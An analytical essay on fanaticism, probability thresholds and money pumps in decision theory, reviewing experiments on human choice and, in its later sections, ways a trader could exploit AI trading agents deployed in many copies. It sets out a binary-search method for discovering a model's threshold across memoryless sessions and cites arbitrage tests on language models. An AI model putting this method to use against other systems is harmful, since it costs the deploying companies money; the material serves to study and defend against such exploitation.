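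Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers her a ticket for another such game, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The round trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

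If Lin looked ahead, she would stay at home. But Russell and Isaacs also describe a version in which she pays $50 to avoid a meeting where she would learn her own ticket's result and swap the ticket.

Lin satisfies Independence for mixtures of finitely many prospects but violates an extension of it. Countable Independence concerns two lists of prospects, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, which may be infinite, and probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to one. If each Y is at least as good as the corresponding X, then

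Σ pᵢYᵢ is at least as good as Σ pᵢXᵢ

and it is strictly better if some Y with a positive probability is strictly better than its X.

To see the violation, let G be the St. Petersburg game. G is a mixture of its possible prizes, $2, $4, $8 and so on. It is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself, with the same probabilities. Lin prefers G to each of the prizes, so the axiom implies that the mixture of copies is better than the mixture of prizes. But both mixtures are G, which can't be better than itself.

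Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting Independence support its countable version almost as well. In both cases, violating the axiom leads people to choose dominated plans, avoid information and reject expert advice. So a critic who uses money pumps against discounters can't recommend unbounded utility without explaining why infinite cases should be treated differently. Gustafsson says that expected utility maximizers with foresight avoid exploitation even when the series of offers is infinite, but he restricts the theory to prospects with finitely many outcomes, which excludes Lin's tickets.

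Recklessness causes similar trouble outside expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff and use recklessness to find a second one so large that a ½ chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. They then find a third such that a ¼ chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. Assuming transitivity and a weak form of dominance, a gamble that offers all these chances together is better than every prize it can pay. The St. Petersburg game caused trouble for Lin because it has this same feature.

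Our agent avoids this trap because, under tail discounting, it values the St. Petersburg game at about $9.99. If it learned that a ticket had won $16 or more, as one in eight do, it would prefer the money to a new game.

Barrett argues that money pumps therefore give no reason to prefer fanaticism, and may favour moderation, his term for rejecting it. One of his reasons is that fanatics can lose arbitrarily large amounts, but discounters can too. In the version of the Independence pump where the agent paid $39, it will pay $39 million if the trader multiplies all the payoffs by a million. The remaining difference is that a discounter never pays more than its ticket is worth to it, whereas Lin would pay any finite sum to swap a known result for one fixed game. But the discounter's pump needs only two offers and finite prizes, while Lin's needs a game that nobody could fund. Barrett's comparison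 seems to establish at most that money pumps favour neither side.

### The costs of a ceiling

An agent that maximizes expected utility, with utility bounded above and below, satisfies both Independence and Countable Independence, so neither pump works on it. This would settle the question if avoiding sure losses were all that mattered.

The objections to a ceiling concern its effect on other choices. Barrett imagines someone who is almost certain that the world contains 10 billion happy lives, but gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to being the only person in it. They must choose between an option that adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is large and one that adds a single life if the world is small. If 10 billion lives is close enough to the ceiling, the ceiling makes the second option better. Barrett calls this worse than fanaticism, because it means choosing a tiny chance of a tiny gain over a near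 certainty of an enormous one.

The ceiling also makes distant events matter. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could have trivial value if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies. Discounters face a milder form of this problem, as the example of the inheritance and the mugger showed.

Preferences can satisfy Countable Independence without a ceiling. Russell and Isaacs derive a weaker condition, Limitedness, which rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. They illustrate it with Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so she prefers whichever prospect gives her the better chance of the aquarium and considers the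 park only to break ties.

Maggie avoids Lin's losses, but she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. So an agent can be safe from this kind of exploitation and still let tiny probabilities decide its choices.

| Theory | Pascal's mugger | Independence pump | St. Petersburg pump | Property in the three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no ceiling | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Reckless |
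| Expected utility with a ceiling | Refuses if the ceiling is low enough | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Timid |
| Tail discounting | Refuses, unless it already has a non-negligible chance of something as good | Pays | Doesn't pay | Timid |

### The case for moderation

Barrett starts from the view that fanaticism is so implausible that only very strong arguments could justify it. He then argues that each argument against moderates either affects only some versions of their view or applies to fanatics too. He answers the devil's series of offers by making the threshold vague. Some chances are clearly negligible, but no single offer seems to turn a serious chance into a negligible one, just as removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap.

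Barrett finds difference-making discounting the most attractive version. The agent works out how each option would change what was going to happen anyway, and applies tail discounting to the changes. It can then refuse the mugger no matter what else it expects to inherit.

But Barrett describes another money pump that works against this version. Adapted to our threshold, it starts with an agent that has $1 million for certain. The trader offers a $50 bonus for taking on a 0.0008 chance of losing the million. The agent ignores that chance and will pay up to $50 for the deal. Its new position then becomes the status quo, and the trader offers the same deal again, with a separate 0.0008 chance that adds to the first. The agent accepts. Finally, the trader offers to restore the original position. This would remove a 0.0016 chance of losing the million, which is too large to ignore, so the agent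 will pay about $500. It has then paid nearly $600 to return to where it began.

This agent doesn't look ahead, but Barrett says a similar scheme works on one that does. A tail discounter avoids the cycle because it ranks the three positions by their final amounts, so it accepts the first deal and refuses the second. The version that best matches Barrett's intuitions is therefore also easier to exploit.

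Monton's defence addresses exploitation less directly. He complains that expected utility maximizers will probably end up badly off. That is a reason to refuse long shots, but it doesn't explain why an agent should pay to keep a ticket it already has. An agent with a ceiling could also use the same complaint to justify its own refusals.

Rethink Priorities' argument that very low estimates are unreliable is more relevant, because it limits when an agent should round down. In the Independence pump, the agent knows all the odds, so if it rounds down only when its evidence is too coarse to support a definite figure, it would count the 0.00075 chance and refuse to pay. It might still be exploitable when its evidence is coarse, because it could dismiss a vague chance of a prize now while knowing that it would take that chance seriously once an unlikely first condition had been met. The trader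 wouldn't need to know the odds either, because the agent would pay before anything happened.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. As Barrett reports, Wilkinson warns against trusting first intuitions about small probabilities. Russell and Isaacs give a reason to be cautious about intuitions about large payoffs too. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would to save 2,000. If people respond so weakly to scale, their reluctance to chase enormous payoffs may be poor evidence about what is rational. This weakens the moderates' starting point, but it doesn't affect whether a discounter can be exploited.

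Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns lives that the agent can't affect. Barrett illustrates the reasoning with five equally likely states, using a high probability to keep the table short.

| Lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
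| Safe option plus background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the background included, both options give an equal chance of 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives. In the remaining case, the long shot gives 1,000 and the safe option gives 5, so the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option. Someone who doesn't prefer the long shot without the background must either let unrelated lives change their ranking or reject stochastic dominance.

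Barrett answers with a result by Jeffrey Russell. If value is unbounded, stochastic dominance already conflicts with the principle that adding the same prospect to two options never changes their ranking. Fanatics can't satisfy both principles either, although for them the conflict arises only with prospects that have infinitely many outcomes. This argument also isn't about exploitation, since nobody in the example pays for anything.

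Christian Tarsney gives fanaticism less support than Wilkinson does. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), he proposes stochastic dominance as a general principle of choice. He shows that when an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of its choice, many options with a higher expected value also stochastically dominate their rivals. The principle then requires the agent to take many ordinary gambles that maximize expected value, but doesn't require it to take those that depend on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme payoff. An agent could therefore refuse the mugger without a fixed probability threshold, though this doesn't guarantee that its refusals will be consistent over a series of trades.

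## Checking the tests against how people choose

The tests so far have used an agent with an exact rule. Psychologists and economists have tried similar offers on ordinary people, many of them students, who follow no explicit threshold. The results show how the way a risk is presented changes what people choose, but not which choices are rational.

### A risk per trip and a risk per lifetime

Every driver accepts a long series of small risks. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many independent trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and of at least one disabling injury about 33%. Our agent would ignore both risks on any single trip,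 but the combined risk of injury would reach its threshold after 101 trips, or less than seven weeks of driving.

Few motorists wore seat belts at the time, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people were judging the risk one trip at a time. They recruited 38 men and 41 women, with a median age of 21, through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to read the odds for either a single trip or 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of the 41 people (10%) expected the information to change how often they wore a belt. In the 40,000-trip group, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the 40,000-trip group.

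The two groups had reported similar belt use beforehand, so the difference probably came from what they read. But the first group also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the second that it was "quite important", so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the arithmetic and how much from the advice. Later everyone saw both sets of odds with both arguments, and 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing. The study measured only what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that the new attitude might not last through many more safe trips.

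The same paper reports an insurance experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm. They could insure against five hazards, each with an average loss of $495 and a premium of $500.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | People who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $247,500 | 33% |
| 0.01 | $49,500 | 45% |
| 0.05 | $9,900 | 52% |
| 0.10 | $4,950 | 49% |
| 0.25 | $1,980 | 73% |

The fewest players bought the policy against the largest loss, which would have meant losing the farm. Someone who dislikes risk should want that policy most. The paper doesn't give the number of players.

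The table doesn't establish that people have thresholds. The share who insured rises gradually, as it would if different players ignored probabilities below different levels, but it could also rise this way if nobody had a threshold. Slovic and colleagues also mention that people treat insurance as an investment and prefer policies that are likely to pay out. A player with that motive might give a chance of 0.002 too little weight without ignoring it.

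### Two choices on one sheet of paper

Adding up 40,000 car trips takes some arithmetic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a much easier test in 1981, with only two choices, both in front of the subject at once. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, ran a version of it with 190 people at University College London. The first choice is between

- A: a sure gain of £2.40
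- B: a 25% chance of gaining £10, and otherwise nothing.

The second is between

- C: a sure loss of £7.50
- D: a 75% chance of losing £10, and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer a sure gain but gamble to avoid a loss, so they pick A and D. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50. A and D are therefore stochastically dominated, because B and C are 10 pence better at the same odds.

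Each subject saw one of four versions.

| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Two choices, hypothetical money | 44 | 34% |
| Two choices, hypothetical, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| One choice among the four combinations, real money | 45 | 0% |

The last row is the most informative because nobody chose the dominated pair when the experimenters did the addition. The people who chose it elsewhere therefore hadn't wanted that combination. They had judged each choice separately, which Rabin and Weizsäcker call narrow bracketing. Larger amounts didn't make people more careful, although those amounts were hypothetical.

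Rabin and Weizsäcker also put hypothetical choices to 1,130 people from a representative panel of American households. In dollars and with the larger amounts, 66% chose A and D when the choices were separate and 6% when they were combined. In three new examples, an average of 40% to 50% chose the dominated pair when the choices were separate. In one of these examples, 29% still chose it when they saw the combinations written out, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. A statistical model attributes about 89% of decisions to narrow bracketing, but it assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk.

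None of these gambles involves a small probability. Our agent would get the London test right even if it made the choices one at a time. A tail discounter values B at just under £2.50 and D at a loss of just over £7.50, so it picks B and C. People can therefore lose money by judging choices separately, even if they don't ignore small probabilities.

The amount a person would give up, on average, to avoid a gamble's uncertainty may change when the same sum is added to all the gamble's payoffs. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that if it does, and the person judges choices separately, they can end up with a dominated pair. It is enough to offer them a sure payment slightly too small to tempt them away from one version of the gamble and another just large enough to tempt them away from the other.

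This result yields a new test for discounters. Suppose an agent that uses baseline stochastic discounting, and so measures gains and losses from the status quo, faces two choices:

- $9.98 for certain, or a gamble that loses $20,000 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise pays $10
- $20,000 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing with probability 0.0005 and otherwise pays $20,010.

In the first choice, the agent ignores the loss, values the gamble at $9.995 and takes it. In the second, the bad outcome is a missed gain, which this rule counts, so the agent values the gamble at half a cent less than $20,000 and takes the sure sum. Overall, it has a 0.0005 chance of ending with nothing and otherwise gets $20,010. The opposite choices would have given it exactly $9.98 more at the same odds. A tail discounter avoids this result because it has no zero point, so it ignores the bad outcome in both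 choices and takes both gambles.

### Choices made in stages

Economists have also studied how people handle a gamble that comes in stages. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) used decision trees in which the three kinds of chooser behave differently. One set had appeared in an earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998).

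In the central tree of that set, the subject can stop at once and take a gamble that pays £31 with probability 0.25 and £1 otherwise. A subject who goes on has a 0.25 chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and a 0.8 chance of £50. A subject who doesn't reach the second choice gets nothing.

Suppose someone prefers the certain £30 to the 0.8 chance of £50. Seen from the start, though, the two plans for going on offer a 0.25 chance of £30 or a 0.2 chance of £50, and this person likes the second plan best of all. What happens next depends on how they choose:

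- A naive chooser goes on, intending to try for the £50, and then takes the £30. That amounts to a 0.25 chance of £30, which is £1 worse at the same odds than the gamble available at the start.
- A sophisticated chooser foresees this and stops at once.
- A resolute chooser goes on and tries for the £50 as planned.

The naive chooser loses here for the same reason as in Kosonen's reverse scheme, by failing to foresee a change of mind.

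Fifty students at the University of York worked through 12 such trees, with prizes of up to £150. Each student also bid for every tree against four others. One tree was then drawn at random, and its highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and received whatever the tree had paid out. For each student, Hey and Lotito then fitted a model of preferences in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank, as it does in tail discounting. They fitted one version of the model for each kind of chooser and classified the student by the version that fitted best.

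Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 people in Rome. Each person divided €40 between two options with known probabilities. A random draw selected one option, and the person divided the money on it between two further options. A second draw selected one of those, and the money on it was the person's winnings for that problem. Each person faced 27 such problems and received the winnings from one of them.

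For example, this separates some of the types when one option at each stage has a probability of 0.6. For one set of preferences that Hey and Panaccione work out, both a naive and a resolute chooser first put €25.55 on the likelier option. If that option comes up, the resolute chooser puts €18.33 of that money on the likelier option at the next stage, as planned, while the naive chooser reconsiders and splits the money evenly. A sophisticated chooser divides the €40 evenly at the start and the remaining €20 evenly later. A myopic chooser, who treats the first stage as the last, does the same, so the experiment also needed problems with other odds.

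| Best-fitting type | Hey and Lotito, 50 people | Hey and Panaccione, 71 people |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 (50%) | 9 (13%) |
| Myopic | not tested | 7 (10%) |
| Resolute | 20 (40%) | 39 (55%) |
| Sophisticated | 5 (10%) | 16 (23%) |

The rate of naive choice differs between the two experiments, but resolute choosers outnumber sophisticated ones in both. The same is true among people whose fitted preferences clearly depart from expected utility theory, the only people whose choices should depend on their type. Of the 28 such students in York, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and one sophisticated. Of the 35 such people in Rome, 24 were resolute, seven sophisticated, two naive and two myopic.

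Many individual classifications are weakly supported. Hey and Lotito class one of the three students whose detailed fits they publish as naive, but by their formula the probabilities for that student are about 34% naive, 33% resolute and 33% sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione found that for 35 of their 71 subjects, the best-fitting type was not significantly better than the others at the 5% level. Of the remaining 36, 61% were resolute. When they simulated subjects of known type, their method nearly always classified naive, resolute and sophisticated choosers correctly but misclassified 30% of the myopic ones.

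If these shares were typical, a trader who knew nothing about a customer would have little reason to start with the Independence pump, which works only on people with foresight. In York, naive people outnumbered sophisticated ones five to one. In Rome, 16 people were naive or myopic and 16 were sophisticated. But the trader would have to redesign the offers, because the trees test people who prefer a sure sum but switch to the larger prize once both prizes are unlikely, and our agent switches the other way.

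The large number of resolute choosers surprised Hey and Lotito. They suggest that the 15 minutes students had to study and practise each set of four trees may explain it, because that was long enough to settle on a plan. Their design also made it easier to stick to a plan. In the tree described above, doing so means giving up £30 for a gamble worth £40 on average, and in the other two sets the gamble again has the higher average payoff. Someone who turns down £30 for a good chance of £50 may still refuse to keep Kosonen's gamble R, with its 49% risk of losing $1 million.

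### Small stakes, inferred thresholds and no adversary

The sums at stake were small. In London, the most a subject could lose on the two choices was £10, and the experimenters had told subjects a day earlier that they would receive £22 for attending. The larger amounts were hypothetical. No experimenter can impose a ruinous loss on a volunteer, so these experiments can't show how people behave when ignoring a risk could ruin them.

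Most of the probabilities were also far too large to test a threshold. Even after combining choices or stages, the smallest was 0.0625 in the London test, 0.05 in the York trees and 0.04 in Rome, so our agent would not have ignored any of them. Only the work on seat belts and insurance involved small enough probabilities, and a threshold is one of several explanations for what people did there. A direct test would use real money and known probabilities, lowering the probability step by step to see whether a person's valuation falls suddenly to zero or just shrinks.

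No one in these experiments tried to exploit the subjects either. The experimenters fixed the problems in advance and made no profit from mistakes, whereas a trader could watch what a person accepts and adjust the next offer. Those adjustments might make the losses larger than in the experiments, but they might also make people suspicious enough to stop. An adversary isn't always necessary, though. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that someone who judges each decision separately in a large and varied set will end up with a dominated combination if even one pair of decisions has the right form.

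## Protecting an AI system deployed in many copies

A trader can question an AI system for far longer than a psychologist can question a volunteer, who gets tired or suspicious after a few dozen choices. This is because the system's developer may run many thousands of copies at once and let anyone with an account use them. Suppose a company deploys our agent to trade on its behalf. Each copy works in its own session, a single conversation or task that starts without any record of the others.

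Deploying an AI system in many copies gives a trader advantages that nobody has against a single person. Every copy follows the same rule, so a trader who has seen one choose can predict what the others will choose. Repeating an offer costs almost nothing. And if sessions share no memory, a copy that loses money can't warn the next one.

### Finding the threshold

The trader can look for the threshold by offering a copy one cent to bear some chance of losing $100,000. The copy takes the cent if it ignores that chance and refuses otherwise. The trader starts with a chance of one half, which the copy refuses, so the threshold is lower. The next offer uses a chance of one quarter, and each later offer cuts the remaining range in half. Twenty offers, each in a new session, narrow the range to one part in 2²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. For our agent, the search ends between 0.0009995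 and 0.0010004.

The copies accept only three of the 20 offers, so the search costs the trader three cents. The trader may profit from it, because the three risks the copies accept cost the company about $297 on average.

Language models usually choose with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much, as Buchanan and Foster explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). Randomness slows the trader's search but doesn't prevent it. If a copy gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the trader can make each offer in nine separate sessions and take the majority answer. A search of 20 steps then takes 180 offers, and the trader has about a 98% chance of getting every step right.

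The company could give each copy its own threshold, drawn at random between 0.0005 and 0.0015. The trader then can't find one threshold that all the copies share, but can still exploit them all by using probabilities outside that range. In the Independence pump, the agent pays a cent to keep itself from later swapping $100 for gamble A. Suppose the unlikely event E has a probability of 0.002, and A is a 0.1 chance of $5,000. Before anyone knows whether E has happened, the chance of winning the $5,000 is 0.0002, which every copy ignores. The chance of getting the $100 is 0.002, which every copy counts, so every copy pays the cent.

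### What the trader needs

With the original numbers, a one-cent fee in each of a million sessions adds up to $10,000. Each copy pays one cent for a ticket it values at several cents, so no copy detects the pattern.

But sending the same message a million times works only if the copies already hold tickets that pay $100 if E happens. If the trader gave the tickets away and each session had its own event, about 1,500 tickets would pay out, costing the trader $150,000. The trader couldn't sell them at cost either, because a ticket is worth 15 cents on average and a tail discounter would pay only about five cents for it.

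The trader also has to be sure which rule the copies follow. If they maximized expected utility, they would refuse to pay the cent, and about 1,500 of them would swap their $100 for A. About 750 would win $1,000, and the trader would lose about $600,000 after keeping the $100 from each swap.

The trader's credibility is less of an obstacle. A tail discounter pays the cent even if it thinks the trader probably won't offer the swap, and since the copies always pay, the trader never has to show that the offer was genuine.

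A very low threshold is harder to find. At a probability just above Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, a copy would refuse the one-cent fee only if the possible loss exceeded about $20 trillion. No company could pay that, and a copy that knew this wouldn't believe the offer as stated.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Some writers on AI safety think advanced systems won't have exploitable preferences, because developers will work hard to make the systems competent and being exploitable interferes with competence. On this view, an advanced system would act as if it maximized expected utility, and nobody would need to protect it from money pumps.

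The philosopher Bales rejects this argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which PhilPeople dates to 2025. Bales notes that competition hasn't removed exploitable procedures elsewhere. Company boards, for example, often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular. Exploitable preferences also do no harm unless someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the means. Such a person could often use fraud or economic power instead, which also work on expected utility maximizers.

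Removing exploitable preferences also takes effort that developers could spend on something more useful, such as making the system better at financial reasoning. Exact expected utility calculations also become intractable when a system represents the world in fine detail. Bales concludes that the pressure to be competent may bring AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face, but that we shouldn't expect them to be immune to exploitation.

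Deploying a system in many copies changes this balance. Strangers can easily learn its preferences, and with millions of users, it is more likely that at least one wants to exploit them. The means to do so are harder to find. The trader, for example, could lose $600,000. Developers also have more reason to fix a weakness that many people can reach, so Bales's argument is more reassuring if we expect them to fix it than if we hope it won't matter.

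Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* objects to an earlier step. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly prove that an agent which doesn't maximize expected utility will end up with something worse than it could have had. Thornley finds that none of these theorems proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that maximizing expected utility amounts to satisfying Independence, Continuity and the other two axioms, but it doesn't cover exploitation. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation, but their assumptions about how the agent chooses may be false. One reply is that "coherence theorem" was always a loose name for results that connect avoiding some kind of self-defeating choice with some kind of consistency. That makes part of the dispute about terminology, but the money-pump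 assumptions still need defending.

Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't create one. Such an agent might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg, losing the dollar. Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If the agent looks ahead and knows which trades are coming, this policy prevents the loss without making the agent act against any of its preferences.

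This policy doesn't protect our agent, whose preferences are complete. Suppose it refuses to pay the cent and E then happens. The option it turned down would now give it $99.99, which it likes less than A, so the policy allows the swap. The agent could instead apply the policy to its options as it ranked them before E happened, but then it would have to keep the $100 even though it now prefers A. This is resolute choice, which can also commit an agent to a gamble with a 49% chance of losing $1 million.

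### One choice or all of them

Whether a copy should consider only its own session or all the sessions together depends partly on whose decision it is making. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent might act for the individual user whose place it takes, or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. Thoma mentions computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's related question of where one artificial agent ends and another begins.

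In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to either of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first accident and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer must decide 100 such independent cases in advance. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma says the safer choice looks unreasonably cautious from the designer's position.

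The example concerns risk aversion, but the choice of perspective also matters for an agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling beside the road. The car has a 0.3% chance of killing that person if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two other people if it changes lanes.

Suppose we divide both chances by ten and let changing lanes use an extra cent's worth of fuel. A car with our agent's threshold ignores both risks and stays in its lane to save the cent. Over a million such encounters, cars that follow this rule save $10,000 in fuel and kill about 300 people, compared with about 200 if they had changed lanes.

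A designer who applied the threshold to all million encounters together would count any independent risk above about one in a billion per encounter. The cars would then change lanes, but they could still ignore Pascal's mugger if his promise had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true. AI systems can realistically operate at this scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that users may encounter a one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times a day.

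Judging all the choices together has drawbacks, as Thoma acknowledges. Designers or regulators would decide matters that individuals used to decide, and users would bear risks they might have refused. Letting users choose their own risk settings would respect their differences, but would almost certainly lead to worse results overall. Thoma doesn't think we can avoid this choice by saying the agent acts for everyone, because someone still has to decide which decision problem it faces.

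Thoma's calculations assume that the cases are independent, but copies of one system may not be. If a software fault makes every car misjudge the same situation, the losses won't average out. That is a reason to consider the copies together, and it also means the average loss multiplied by the number of copies doesn't fully describe the danger.

### Proposals to ignore or trim extreme cases

Razdan's unreviewed paper *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes that AI agents ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. Razdan is mainly concerned with a version of Pascal's mugger who might get an AI system to disclose secrets as well as hand over money.

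Razdan bases the threshold on the probability that the agent's reasoning has failed, for example because of a hardware fault or deception. Razdan suggests this probability might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. The argument is that if a hypothesis is less likely than such a failure, a failure is always the better explanation of any evidence for it, so the agent can ignore the hypothesis.

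This doesn't follow. Suppose an agent reads that a particular 12-digit number has won a lottery. Beforehand, that number had a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning, 100 times smaller than the agent's chance of malfunctioning. But a malfunctioning agent could have read any of a trillion numbers, so it was unlikely to read this one. After reading it, the agent should be nearly certain that the number won.

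Razdan presents the proposal as a way to build "unexploitable" agents, but leaves sequential decisions to future work. The Independence pump is a sequential decision, and a trader can design one for any threshold. Razdan also suggests that a committee of independent agents could safely use a lower threshold than a single agent, because a majority of them would rarely fail together, but copies of one model may well do so. Even a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ isn't negligible for some deployments, since a system that makes a billion decisions a day would meet an event with that probability about once every ten days.

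In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) trim a different kind of extreme. They imagine a firefighting robot that has time to search only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one person, and the room on the left has a 50% chance of containing four. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory that favours the left room, and 1% to a theory of absolute duties that favours the right.

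| | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The duty-based theory uses such large numbers that it determines the robot's choice despite its low credence. Szabo and colleagues propose using a median, or an average that excludes extreme scores. With a median weighted by credence, the robot goes left. An agent could follow these rules and still count every unlikely outcome, because the rules limit only the influence of unlikely moral theories.

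Neither paper describes a deployed system that uses a probability threshold. The studies of language models below don't identify one either, but they weren't designed to find one.

### Tests of language models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested whether a trader could profit from the probabilities that models state. They asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges, putting each question in a separate session to imitate users who share no context. In one case, a model gave one range a probability of 0.4000 and the adjoining range 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. If the model traded at these prices, someone could buy from it a bet paying $1 on each of the two ranges, sell it a bet paying $1 on the combined range, and gain about three cents whatever the stock's return.

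The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the profit tenfold. These losses arose because the models' probabilities were inconsistent, not because the models ignored small ones. The losses are hypothetical, since nobody could trade at the stated prices, but the test illustrates how a model may give a reasonable answer in every session and still contradict itself across sessions.

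A trader who has found a guaranteed profit can increase it indefinitely by raising all the stakes, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a test for such a profit as pass or fail. Andrews and Sarkar instead measure the profit per dollar staked, which lets them compare models.

A trader can even exploit differences in how a system answers when a question is worded differently. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports tests on small language models whose answers were nearly consistent within one question format. By comparing answers across formats, or answers to a claim and its negation, a trader could guarantee a gain of up to 15 cents per dollar.

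Dragonevskiy then trained models against a simulated trader, which reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold. But in half the runs the models gave uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy also trained them to match their confidence to the facts. In the largest model tested, very consistent answers often came with near-total confidence, so a system can become harder to exploit without becoming better informed.

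Other studies test preferences instead of probabilities. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates $200 for one flight and $150 for another, it should also estimate that $50 would make up for exchanging the first for the second. The researchers found large and persistent inconsistencies. An AI assistant that traded on such judgments could overpay for an exchange, even with no risk involved.

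Evidence on circular preferences is mixed. In their preprint, Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models choices between investments described by expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, but their preferences could shift with an option's position in the list, or when the list included a clearly inferior third option. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more inconsistency than random noise would explain, in every combination of model and data it tested. Some of the difference may arise because one of its data sets concerns moral dilemmas, which are harder to rank than investments described by two numbers. The second study also used a stricter test, which a model can fail without having the circular preferences that the dean exploited.

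*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results like these vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends treating them as diagnostics of a particular trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

Only a few tests come close to measuring whether AI models ignore small probabilities. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five recent models chose a gamble over a sure sum in 94% to nearly 100% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% when it had the lower. Models that ignore very small chances could still produce these results if few of the gambles depended on such chances. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests axioms including Independence and Continuity. But a violation of Independence wouldn't be enough to show that a model ignores probabilities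 below some threshold, because people whose choices follow the Allais pattern violate it too.

The closest behaviour to neglecting small probabilities appears in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), where models faced the same choice repeatedly. In two tasks, both the models and human participants usually chose the option with the lower expected value, as if they gave rare events too little weight. An agent can behave this way without ignoring probabilities below a threshold. For example, if it relies on its last five results, a one-in-ten event will be missing from them about 59% of the time.

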